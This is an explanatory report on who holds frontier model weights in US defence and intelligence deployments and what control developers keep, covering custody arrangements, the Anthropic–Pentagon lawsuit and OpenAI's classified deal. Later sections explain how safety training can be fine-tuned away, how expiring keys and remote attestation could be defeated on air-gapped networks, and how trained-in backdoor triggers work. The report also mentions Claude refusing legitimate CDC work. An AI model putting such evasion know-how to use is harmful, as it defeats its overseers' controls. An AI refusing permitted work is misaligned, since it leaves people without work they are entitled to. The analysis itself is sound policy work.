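# What control a developer keeps over AI model weights held by a government

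## What does a government get when it gets a model's weights?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, code and other output in response to written instructions. A few companies train the most capable ones, known as frontier models. Most customers use these models over the internet, while the company keeps them on computers it controls. Governments often cannot work that way, because secret material has to stay on government networks and the model has to run there too. US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

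That order comes from a lawsuit. Anthropic sued after the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025) named it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that lets the department exclude a supplier from national-security systems. The two had disagreed over what the department could use Claude for. In August 2026 the court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Part of the case depended on what a company can technically still do to a model once a government has a copy. The answer varies with which parts of the model are included in the copy and who holds it.

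### What is in the file and what is not

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the US research institute RAND, defines them as the learnable parameters that encode an AI's core intelligence. They are stored in one or more files. At two bytes per weight, 70 billion weights take up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

To run a model, a computer loads the weights into memory and converts the user's text into lists of numbers. It passes those lists through many layers of arithmetic, most of it multiplication by the weights. The result is a probability for every possible next fragment of text. The computer picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. This process, called inference, requires specialised chips and fairly ordinary software, but no help from the developer.

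Running a model also leaves its weights unchanged. When Microsoft put OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated network for US intelligence agencies in May 2024, Fortune (2024) described that copy as static, meaning it could read files but not learn from them. A model delivered this way stays the same until someone replaces it.

The file containing a model's weights is valuable because training is the expensive part. VentureBeat reported the argument that anyone who acquires it could use the full model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, told VentureBeat that he spent probably half his time thinking about how to protect "that one file".

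Fine-tuning changes the numbers. AWS's *Capability 4. Providing secure access, usage, and implementation*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business Amazon Web Services, describes it as supplying labelled examples to improve a model's performance on particular tasks. The computer runs the model on an example, measures how far the output falls from the wanted answer, and works out how that error would change if each weight were slightly larger or smaller. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

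new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the error with respect to that weight)

Anyone who has a model's weights, some examples and computing power can fine-tune the model for any purpose.

Safety training changes the weights in much the same way as other training. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests or handle them carefully, and the result is stored in the weights with everything else the model has learned. A government that gets the weights therefore gets the safety training too, but anyone who can fine-tune the model can change it. How much of the safety training survives fine-tuning is an empirical question.

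Runtime safeguards are separate programs that run alongside the model. One might read each prompt before the model receives it, another might score each answer, and either might block the exchange or alert staff. Copying the weights does not copy these programs. Someone has to install them, keep them switched on and review what they report.

A usage policy is a set of contract terms in which the customer promises not to use the model for certain things. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon, for instance, ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The policy binds the customer legally, but it isn't part of the weights file, so the model runs the same whether or not the customer complies.

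### Five custody arrangements

Custody refers to who physically holds the weights file and who can read, run, edit or delete it. In most government deployments, different parties hold different powers.

When the model runs on **the developer's own servers**, the agency sends prompts and gets answers through an API, an interface that lets one program make requests of another. Only the developer can read, edit or delete the weights file. The developer can also change a filter, swap the model or close the account whenever its contract allows.

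**A commercial cloud's government region** is a group of data centres that a cloud company sets apart for government and regulated customers, such as Amazon's GovCloud. The developer gives the cloud company a copy of the model. AWS's *Data protection* describes the arrangement for Bedrock, the Amazon service that offers many companies' models through one interface. In each region, Amazon keeps one deployment account per developer, copies the developer's software into it, and gives the developer no access to the account, its logs or the customers' prompts. Amazon therefore holds the deployed copy and can delete it, while the agency can run it. AWS claims that neither Amazon nor the developer can access the weights in GovCloud during inference, but this is the company's description of its own product, and it does not cover a stored file that no one is running.

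AWS says that when a customer tunes a model in Bedrock, Amazon makes a private copy for that customer's use. So where Amazon offers tuning for a model, an agency can change how its copy behaves without access to the weights file. The agency supplies the examples, and Amazon's machines run the training.

**An air-gapped cloud run by a cloud company.** An air-gapped network has no connection to the public internet. Amazon and Microsoft both run such clouds for secret and top-secret work, and to an agency they look much like the ordinary product. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock launches with Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes a managed service in Amazon's Top Secret cloud with a single API, where customers manage no infrastructure and Amazon shares none of their content with model developers. The cloud company holds the weights and can in practice read, edit or delete them, within whatever limits its contracts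 and security design impose. The agency runs the model and, if the service offers tuning, can have a copy altered, but the developer has no remote access.

An agency or national laboratory that owns the machines holding a model's weights can run the model and choose whether to delete the file. For example, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado, its supercomputer on a classified network, was running OpenAI's o3 model. Whether the owner's engineers can also read and edit the file depends on the form in which it arrived. Microsoft describes two ways to get weights onto an isolated cluster: pack them into the software image that the cluster loads, or download them beforehand to a private file share. Unless the developer has added encryption, either method leaves an ordinary file in storage that the cluster's owner administers.

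When a developer publishes a model's weights openly, anyone can download the file. A government that downloads it can read, run, edit and delete its copy, and the developer can delete only its own. Some of these models, including Meta's Llama, are also available in GovCloud alongside closed ones. An agency that calls Llama through Bedrock does not hold the file, but could download the weights the same day.

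### A copy inside the network, and a file that engineers can open

A copy of a model's weights can sit inside a government's perimeter, even in its own building, while nobody who works there can open it. So "The Pentagon has Claude on its classified network" mostly describes where the computers are rather than who has the file.

Google sells a version of its Gemini models that runs at the customer's site. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation*, confidential virtual machines protect the weights while they are in use. These are sealed compartments on a server, and the processor keeps their contents encrypted in memory so that the server's administrator cannot simply read them. Through remote attestation, the machine also proves to an outside checker that it is running only the approved software. NVIDIA, whose chips Google uses for this,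 says the method lets model owners guard against unauthorised access and tampering.

The connected product needs a constant internet connection to maintain its attestation, according to Google Cloud, but the air-gapped networks used for secret work have none. Google also sells an air-gapped version that runs on hardware it supplies (Sambi, 2026, *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*). Any attestation there has to happen inside the perimeter, on equipment that the developer cannot inspect from outside, so the protection is harder to check remotely than on a less secret, connected network.

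An agency with a sealed copy of the weights can give the model any prompt, and may get answers the developer would dislike, but it cannot train the model to stop refusing requests or move it to other machines. If the agency's engineers can open the weights file, it can do both, and it can keep running the model after the licence ends, even if the contract forbids it.

When a cloud company holds the copy of a model, the developer can lose access to it without the government getting the weights. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a deployed Claude model, but this does not establish that Pentagon engineers can retrain one.

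### Four means of control

A developer can influence what a government does with its model in four ways. It can write terms into the contract, train the model to behave in certain ways, run safeguards alongside the model, and decide whether to supply the next model. The court's order describes the first three as layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude.

A developer has leverage over a government through the supply of new models. According to the same order, a Claude model cannot be patched like conventional software; Anthropic has to train a new model, which completely replaces the old one. An agency that wants a better model must therefore go back to a developer. Microsoft added a newer OpenAI model to its secret and top-secret clouds in January 2026 (Microsoft, *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government*, 2026), and AWS added Anthropic's Claude Fable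 5.1 to GovCloud on 1 September (AWS, 2026). But withholding the next model does not stop an agency from running the copy it already has.

In the table, a means of control is "weakened" if the developer depends on someone else's cooperation to use it or can no longer check the result, and "removed" if the developer cannot use it at all.

| Custody arrangement | Contract | Training | Runtime safeguards | Supply of new models |
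|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own servers | Intact | Intact | Intact | Intact |
| Commercial cloud's government region | Weakened: developer cannot see prompts | Intact, unless the service offers tuning | Weakened: usually in the hands of the cloud company or customer | Intact |
| Air-gapped cloud | Weakened: developer cannot see prompts | Intact, unless the service offers tuning | Weakened or removed, depending on the contract | Intact |
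| Agency's or laboratory's machines | Weakened: developer cannot see prompts | Weakened if engineers can open the file | Removed, unless the agency agrees to run them | Intact |
| Openly published weights | Weakened: a public licence only | Weakened: any holder can retrain | Removed | Weakened: developer cannot refuse one government alone |

No entry in the contract column is "removed", because a contractual promise stays enforceable wherever the weights go. But the promise protects the developer less once the developer cannot tell whether the customer is keeping it.

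Runtime safeguards vary most from deal to deal. In a commercial cloud, the cloud company can take them over. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, which covers Amazon's European sovereign cloud, says Amazon may automatically scan for breaches of its own terms and of the developers' policies, but warns that services differ by region. The Pentagon's version of Claude has a weaker safeguard. A monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but it cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

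OpenAI says it negotiated stronger terms for its own classified work. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only deployment in which OpenAI runs the safeguards, updates the classifiers (programs that sort prompts or answers into allowed and disallowed) and can independently verify that the department respects its limits. If that is accurate, a developer can keep its runtime safeguards on a classified network by making them a condition of the deal. However, this is OpenAI's account of its own contract, and it does not explain how the company sees enough of the classified traffic to verify this, beyond saying that OpenAI staff with security clearances will be "in the loop".

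## How have frontier models reached defence and intelligence networks since 2024?

Where the arrangement is known, frontier models on US defence and intelligence networks mostly run on cloud companies' computers. The clearest exception is at Los Alamos, where the weights are on a supercomputer that belongs to the government laboratory. For several other deployments, including most of the classified ones agreed in 2026, the public record does not show who holds the weights.

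### Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir

A Microsoft executive quoted by Fortune said the May 2024 copy of GPT-4 was the first major language model to run fully separated from the internet. Microsoft could offer it because it received a licence to OpenAI's technology in exchange for large investments in the company, according to CodeProject's *Microsoft launches AI chatbot for spies*. So OpenAI trained the model, but Microsoft installed it and supplied the service to the intelligence agencies.

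Claude became available in a similar way in late 2024, with one more company involved. Palantir, which makes data software for defence and intelligence agencies, offered Claude on its platform, running on Amazon's classified cloud. Palantir also runs the Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon uses to organise intelligence and other data. Analysts used Maven to call up satellite images and drone footage, then fed them to language models to identify targets and write summaries for commanders, according to BBC reporting relayed in Ubiratã Online's *Pentagon encerra uso de ferramentas de IA da Anthropic*.

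In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national-security customers, again through Anthropic's "partner platforms", as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called them. The court also described how a new Claude model reaches Pentagon systems. Anthropic gives the model to the Pentagon or to a prime contractor, the company that holds the main contract with the agency. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies then test the model's security and try it on prompts that mimic real work, comparing its behaviour with baselines and human responses. Anthropic responds to their feedback but does not perform or supervise the tests. Anthropic has a Top Secret facility clearance, which took 18 months of vetting.

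Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to deploy its models on US classified networks. This is hard to reconcile with GPT-4 running on Microsoft's isolated cloud in May 2024. Microsoft made that deployment rather than OpenAI, but Claude was also deployed through intermediaries. The court dated agencies' use of Claude to 2024 but no more precisely, so it is unclear which model came first.

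### Briefcases at Los Alamos

In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would work with Microsoft to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, the Los Alamos supercomputer, for researchers at three national laboratories. The weights arrived that May. An OpenAI representative brought them in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed security, according to Keating's Vox article *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026), as quoted by van der Weij.

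According to Keating, scientists first used Venado for a wide range of research, and in August it moved to a secure network for nuclear weapons work. If so, the weights were already on the machine when it changed networks, and nobody had to deliver them again. Los Alamos National Laboratory says it had always planned the move, so the change probably didn't surprise OpenAI. Still, the machine's owner can decide which network the model is on and, within the contract, what work it does there.

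This is the best-documented case of a frontier developer's closed weights on a government laboratory's own hardware. A contractor, Triad National Security, manages the laboratory for the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. The people who administer Venado therefore probably work for Triad rather than directly for the government. Whether they can open the weights file or only run a sealed copy is not public. The briefcases protected the file in transit, but they are not evidence of how it was protected afterwards.

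In the same week as the Los Alamos deal, OpenAI announced ChatGPT Gov, which Gizmodo described as a specialised version of ChatGPT for government. The model weights presumably stay with OpenAI or a cloud company, as with an ordinary chatbot.

### The July 2025 agreements

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI had received its contract a month earlier. The Pentagon would spend the full $800 million only if it exercised every option in all four contracts (Breaking Defense, *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief*, 2025).

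OpenAI's award was an other transaction agreement for prototypes, according to DefenseScoop. This type of defence contract falls outside most procurement rules, and the two sides negotiate its intellectual-property terms, so an outsider cannot assume that standard procurement clauses settle who may hold or copy the weights. Anthropic and Google also have such agreements with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, according to Infobae's *El Pentágono acelera sus compras de IA militar* (2026), which relays reporting by Wired. The Pentagon can commit up to $500 million through a single agreement without notifying Congress, well above the value of a $200 million award.

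*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the four companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". The report is based on more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The prototypes later became the basis for tools on the Pentagon's classified networks, but an award to build a prototype does not by itself place a model's weights on any particular machine.

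The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office described separate channels for everyday access to models. Some military staff used an Army workspace that runs on software from the company Ask Sage. Others used models inside the Pentagon's data platforms, including Maven. A developer could therefore have a direct contract with the Pentagon while military users reached its model through another company's software.

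### GenAI.mil and the classified networks

In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a portal meant to give more than 3 million military members, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial models. Google's Gemini was the first, and OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and xAI's Grok followed on 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). All three have clearance for Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's highest cloud rating for sensitive unclassified data. Claude has had the same clearance since June 2025 but is not on the portal. The Pentagon had planned to add it before a dispute with Anthropic over usage limits.

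Impact Level ratings apply to cloud hosting, which suggests that the GenAI.mil models run in a commercial cloud's government region. Google is both the developer and a cloud company, so it can serve Gemini without giving the weights to anyone else. It is less clear who hosts ChatGPT Mil and Grok. Ordinary users have nothing close to direct access to the weights. One official complained in Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) that GenAI.mil had no API access at all.

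The classified agreements came in two steps. In late February 2026, just as the Pentagon's relationship with Anthropic was collapsing, OpenAI agreed to deploy its models on the Pentagon's classified network (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*, 2026). OpenAI describes that deployment as cloud-only. On 1 May the Pentagon announced a larger group of suppliers for Impact Levels 6 and 7, the classified levels. The Dallas Express listed seven: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. In its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), Senator Warren's office counted Oracle as an eighth and noted that SpaceX now includes xAI.

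Some of those companies train models, some rent out computers, and some do both. The list doesn't show which company hosts which model, so readers can't tell from it whether an OpenAI model is running in Microsoft's cloud, Amazon's or Oracle's.

### Who holds each copy

"Probably" in the table marks an inference from the type of network or product.

| Date | Model | Network | Contract route | Custody arrangement | Who holds the file |
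|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI's GPT-4 | Isolated cloud for US intelligence | Microsoft, under licence from OpenAI | Air-gapped cloud | Microsoft |
| Late 2024 | Claude | Amazon's classified cloud | Palantir and Amazon | Air-gapped cloud | Amazon; Palantir's access is not public |
| January 2025 | ChatGPT Gov | Varies by agency | Not clear | Developer's servers or a cloud's government region, probably | OpenAI or a cloud company, probably |
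| March 2025 | Claude Gov | Pentagon systems | Anthropic's partner platforms | Air-gapped cloud for classified work, probably | A cloud company, probably |
| May to August 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | Venado, later on a classified network | OpenAI, working with Microsoft and the laboratories | Laboratory's machines | Los Alamos |
| June and July 2025 | Prototypes from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | Not specified in the announcement | Each developer directly with the CDAO | Not public | Not public |
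| December 2025 | Gemini | GenAI.mil, unclassified | Google | Cloud's government region, probably | Google, probably |
| January 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.2 | Microsoft's secret and top-secret clouds | Microsoft | Air-gapped cloud | Microsoft |
| February 2026 | OpenAI models | Pentagon classified network | OpenAI directly | Air-gapped cloud, by OpenAI's account | Not public |
| May 2026 | Models from several developers | Impact Levels 6 and 7 | Developers and cloud companies directly | Not public | Not public |
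| August 2026 | ChatGPT Mil and Grok | GenAI.mil, unclassified | Not clear | Cloud's government region, probably | Not public |

None of these entries is an open-weight release.

The contract papers fill few of the gaps because many are heavily redacted, and by September 2026 the government had released only OpenAI's contract for the classified network. The Intercept had asked only for signed contracts, but OpenAI and the Pentagon say that another OpenAI document it received, an expanded version of the 2025 agreement, is a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that it was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, according to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026).

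### Why the route matters

A contract normally binds only the parties that sign it. When a developer sells through a partner, there are usually at least two contracts, one in which the partner accepts the developer's usage policy and another in which the agency buys a service from the partner. The developer may have no contract with the agency covering that copy of the model.

Anthropic's case partly fits this pattern. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California said that the Pentagon's "platform partners" had agreed to the usage policy. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, referred in a memo to Anthropic's "existing contract with our Prime contractor". If an agency used Claude for something the policy forbids, Anthropic's most obvious claim would be against the partner. Whether the agency had also broken a promise would depend on whether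 the partner had copied the limits into its contract with the agency. The partner might not want to enforce those limits, since the agency is its customer.

Anthropic also had a direct contract, its July 2025 agreement with the CDAO, and Amodei wrote of "our contracts with the Department of War". It is unclear which contract governed the copies on classified systems. Michael's memo suggests it was the prime contractor's, but that is the government's account.

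The supply chain can be even longer when defence contractors sell the government products that contain Claude or that they built with its help. The agency might then not think of itself as a Claude customer.

A government that gets a model through an intermediary can also remove the developer without dealing with it. After President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, State Department staff received instructions to "strip them out as a sub" (subcontractor). The Maven platform stayed in use with different models. According to Vincent, Michael told reporters in September 2026 that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved off Claude months earlier, and that users there had tried newer versions of ChatGPT as well as Grok.

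Replacing a model inside someone else's platform can still be slow. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University, told the BBC that tools like Claude are difficult and time-consuming to remove once they are integrated with larger systems. BBC sources cited by Ubiratã Online also said the military was still using Claude, including in operations related to Iran, until about a week before their account appeared. Michael said the transition was about 90% complete across all classified work, so both accounts could be right if the remaining use was outside Maven.

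A developer can use several routes at once. Under an agreement announced on 27 October 2026, civilian agencies and state and local governments can get Claude directly from Anthropic, from resellers and, as the rollout proceeds, from the major clouds, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*. Two agencies could therefore run the same Claude model even if only one had a contract with Anthropic.

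## Can a developer see or stop what an agency does with its copy?

Anthropic can neither see nor stop what the Pentagon does with the Claude models on Pentagon systems, according to the evidence in Anthropic's lawsuit. OpenAI says it can do both under its own Pentagon agreement because it runs the safeguards itself. But a company that runs the system may still not see how the customer uses it. Microsoft, for example, cut off an Israeli military unit in 2025 based on allegations it had read in a newspaper.

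### The Pentagon's claims about Claude

On 2 March 2026, Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a four-page memo on the risks of using Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the memo was the only analysis behind the supply-chain risk designation. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable its technology, or change the model's behaviour during a military operation, if it felt the Pentagon had crossed its "redlines". He also warned of "drift", in which Claude would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, and of a "black box controlled by a hostile party" that could contain hidden biases or backdoors.

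To disable a running model, Anthropic would need a connection to the machine or a switch it had built into the software beforehand. Drift of the kind Michael described would require someone to change the weights, because running a model doesn't change them. "Backdoor" can mean a secret route into the system or a behaviour trained into the weights that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. A trained-in behaviour would work even on an air-gapped network, because it is part of the weights file.

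Anthropic replied with written declarations from its chief science officer and its head of public sector. The court relied on these declarations to find that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a deployed model. The two officials also responded to the claim about drift by describing a deployed model as static, unable to degrade or change on its own.

Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts or the monitor's risk scores, so only the Pentagon or one of its suppliers could act on those scores. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a parallel case in Washington, adds that the company cannot run any classifiers or "probes" (small programs that look for warning signs in a model's internal calculations) on these deployments. The California court called the usage policy for Pentagon work "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing.

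### What the government left unanswered

The government offered no evidence that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model, and the California court treated this as a concession. On 17 March, Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leadership would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his declaration of 24 March, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from model updates. The government's lawyers later wrote that real-time access to a deployed model was not the department's "true concern".

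They also conceded that Anthropic's technology is no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model. What remained was the argument that Anthropic might poison a future version. Here too the government left several points alone:

- It did not counter Anthropic's evidence that the Pentagon's existing tests would catch vulnerabilities that Anthropic had introduced.
- It did not claim that its audit of the Anthropic technology already in use had found any wrongdoing.
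- It did not contest that the Pentagon decides when to deploy a new Claude model.

The finding that Anthropic has no access seems solid, although all this evidence came from a company with a strong interest in showing that it had no control, and the court decided the case on documents without inspecting the systems. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers run those systems, so they were well placed to find any access Anthropic had, and the government had every reason to tell the court about it.

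The evidence on trained-in triggers is weaker. The Pentagon's checks on a new model could miss a trigger that no tester thought to try, but nobody produced evidence that Anthropic had planted one or intended to.

In September 2026 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a separate designation of Anthropic under a different statute. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court relied instead on Anthropic having trained the model and being able, in theory, to send updates. Neither ruling depends on Anthropic being able to reach a deployed copy.

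### Control before delivery

Anthropic told the appeals court that it can influence how its models work for the Pentagon "only prior to operational deployment". Training is the obvious way to do this, since refusals trained into a model remain in its weights when they are moved onto a classified network.

Refusals are a crude way of stopping misuse. The model has only the prompt and any other material the user supplies, so it cannot check whether a request is authorised, and a refusal does not alert the developer. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some prompts for legitimate work. According to the California court, Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to fix this.

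The two sides also disagreed about whether Anthropic had asked for a say in individual operations. Michael declared that Anthropic's leadership said at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic denies that it ever sought an approval role. Even on Michael's account, the limit would have been contractual, so Claude would still have run if an officer had skipped the call.

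### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI published parts of its Pentagon agreement on 28 February 2026, the day after the government broke with Anthropic. *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reported that no formal contract was understood to exist yet.

OpenAI says it has three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as a "social credit" system. The contract language it published is looser and lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes". It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, and it limits high-stakes decisions similarly. For intelligence work, it bars "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, consistent with a list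 of existing laws and orders.

On 2 March OpenAI announced additional language stating that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", including tracking people with personal data bought from commercial sources. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. The surveillance clause is stricter than before, but it prohibits only intentional surveillance, and intent is hard to judge from a stream of prompts.

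OpenAI relies on its technical arrangements where the contract falls short of its red lines. It says it has full discretion over the safeguards it runs, and that it will not supply models without safety training or put any model on "edge" devices, which are hardware in the field such as drones. Its security-cleared staff will include safety researchers as well as engineers who help the government use the system. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms.

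This would give OpenAI much more control than Anthropic has over Claude Gov. A classifier run by OpenAI could block a prompt, and OpenAI could update the classifier after discovering a new kind of misuse. A cleared researcher could investigate a suspicious pattern that Anthropic would never learn about.

However, the published clauses do not settle what happens if OpenAI's classifier blocks a lawful request. The Pentagon could argue that "all lawful purposes" entitles it to an answer, while OpenAI could point to its discretion over the safeguards. Cleared employees who see a breach in classified material also cannot freely describe it to colleagues who lack clearance, who may include the people deciding whether to end the contract.

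A model that runs only in the cloud can still help to pick targets, as language models connected to the Pentagon's Maven system have reportedly done. OpenAI's argument that a cloud-only deployment could not power weapons covers only fully autonomous ones, which the company says would need a model running on the device. That may be right for a drone that has to work without a data link.

OpenAI also claims that its contract holds the government to surveillance and weapons law as it stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen the limits. The published text gives a date for one document, the Pentagon's January 2023 directive on autonomous weapons. Elsewhere it refers to "applicable law" and "Department policy" without dates, and a government lawyer could read those phrases to mean the law and policy in force at the time.

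Amodei was blunter, calling the safety layer that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed to "safety theater" in an internal memo that The Information published and the California court described. He runs a competitor that had just lost the Pentagon's business, so his assessment is hardly neutral. Outsiders can't easily check OpenAI's description either, because it isn't public whose machines the system runs on. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department to deploy its AI models* reports that when the deal was announced, OpenAI was not yet available on Amazon's cloud, which the government uses. If another company or the Pentagon controls the machines, OpenAI needs that party's cooperation to keep its safeguards on.

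### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

Microsoft's case involved cloud storage and AI services rather than a delivered model. On 6 August 2025, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store recordings of phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft, whose standard terms prohibit that use, announced a review on 15 August and had disabled some of the unit's services by 25 September (Reuters, in Dawn, *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review*, 2025).

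Microsoft ran the data centres but did not look at what the unit had stored there. Its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company does not access customers' content in this type of investigation. Reviewers used Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, emails and internal messages. They found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments.

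Microsoft could switch the services off, but it relied on journalists to learn that it might need to. It switched them off about seven weeks after the article was published, but the unit appears to have moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of publication, according to The Guardian's later reporting, reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Intelligence sources told the newspaper that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's request for comment.

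Microsoft ended the unit's use of certain services, which Anthropic could not have done with Claude on a Pentagon network. But Microsoft could cut off only its own services, so it couldn't stop the unit from continuing the same work with another supplier.

### Encrypted weights and expiring keys

A developer could in principle keep the ability to shut off a model after handing over its weights. It would encrypt the weights with a secret key and deliver the file without the key. When the agency's machine starts up, it requests the key from the developer's server, which sends it with a time limit of, say, 30 days. The machine uses the key to decrypt the weights into protected memory and runs the model. When the time is up, the machine erases the key and the decrypted weights and has to request the key again, so the developer can stop the model by refusing.

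The deadline on a decryption key limits how long the machine may use it, and the machine has to enforce that limit because the key will still decrypt the file after the deadline. An engineer who can read the machine's memory could copy the key or the decrypted weights and ignore the deadline from then on.

Remote attestation is meant to close this gap. The processor contains a private signing key that its manufacturer put there. At start-up the processor calculates a fingerprint of the software, a short number that changes if anyone alters any part of it. The developer's server sends a fresh random number, and the processor returns a signed report:

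report = signature over (software fingerprint, random number)

The server checks that the signature belongs to a genuine processor and that the fingerprint matches software the developer has approved. The random number shows that the report is new rather than a recording of an old one. The server releases the decryption key only after these checks pass.

With both techniques in place, a developer could enforce a good deal:

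- **Time and place.** The model runs only on approved machines and only until the permission lapses.
- **Unmodified weights.** If the fingerprint covers the weights too, an agency cannot fine-tune away the safety training and load the altered copy on the approved system.
- **Runtime safeguards.** If the approved software includes a filter, removing the filter changes the fingerprint and the key does not arrive.

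The developer still would not learn what the agency is asking the model to do unless the approved software sent out prompts or summaries of them, which a customer with secret material would be unlikely to allow. A key also works for unlawful uses as well as lawful ones. A developer that suspects misuse can withhold the next key, but its suspicion has to come from another source.

Anthropic's evidence implies that it has no expiring key or similar control over the Pentagon's copies of Claude. If Anthropic controlled such a key, it could shut the model down by declining to renew the key.

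### What fails on an air-gapped network

A machine on an isolated network cannot contact the developer's server. The agency could run its own key server inside the network, but then it would be renewing its own permission. The developer could instead send a new key by courier every few months. An OpenAI representative carried the weights of o3 into Los Alamos by hand, so physical delivery is possible. But it is slow, and with a three-month key, an agency could go on misusing a model for up to three months after the developer decided to stop it.

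The machine also needs a trustworthy clock. Computers normally check the time against an outside source, but on an air-gapped network the machines' owner sets it. An administrator could keep using an expired key by turning the clock back, unless the hardware has its own protected clock or counts how much the model has run.

Attestation has a similar problem. Someone could carry the developer's random number in and the signed report out on a disk, but the report would describe the machine at one moment, perhaps days earlier, and the agency could change the software afterwards. A sealed device inside the network could keep checking, but the agency would physically possess it. Governments have skilled engineers and plenty of time, so a developer should not assume that sealed hardware would keep out a determined state, though it would probably do more to deter a casual breach of contract.

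### Why a military customer would object

A commander would see an expiring key as a kill switch that someone else controls. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic at their 24 February meeting that the Pentagon had other vendors who "would never hold any veto power" over it, according to Anthropic's undisputed account in the California court's order. The Pentagon also warned that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the D.C. Circuit found that concern reasonable, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

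A late courier, a faulty clock or a bankrupt supplier could stop the model as effectively as a hostile developer could. An enemy might attack the key server, or learn from renewal requests which machines are active and when.

A developer could make the keys last longer, renew them well before they lapse and leave an older model available as a backup. Each measure would make an accidental shutdown less harmful but a deliberate one less useful. A key that lasts a year is unlikely to lapse during a battle, but it is also unlikely to lapse in time to prevent most of the harm from a surveillance programme.

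The court cases give developers another reason to hesitate before keeping an expiring key. Anthropic's best answer to Michael's memo was that it had no way to interfere with a deployed model. A developer with such a key could not say that, and the Pentagon could cite the key as evidence that the company was a supply-chain risk.

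## What is different about models made for governments?

A developer that cannot access a model after delivery must decide before delivery what the model will do for the customer. For US national-security customers, Anthropic has changed its usage policy to allow more uses and changed Claude to refuse less.

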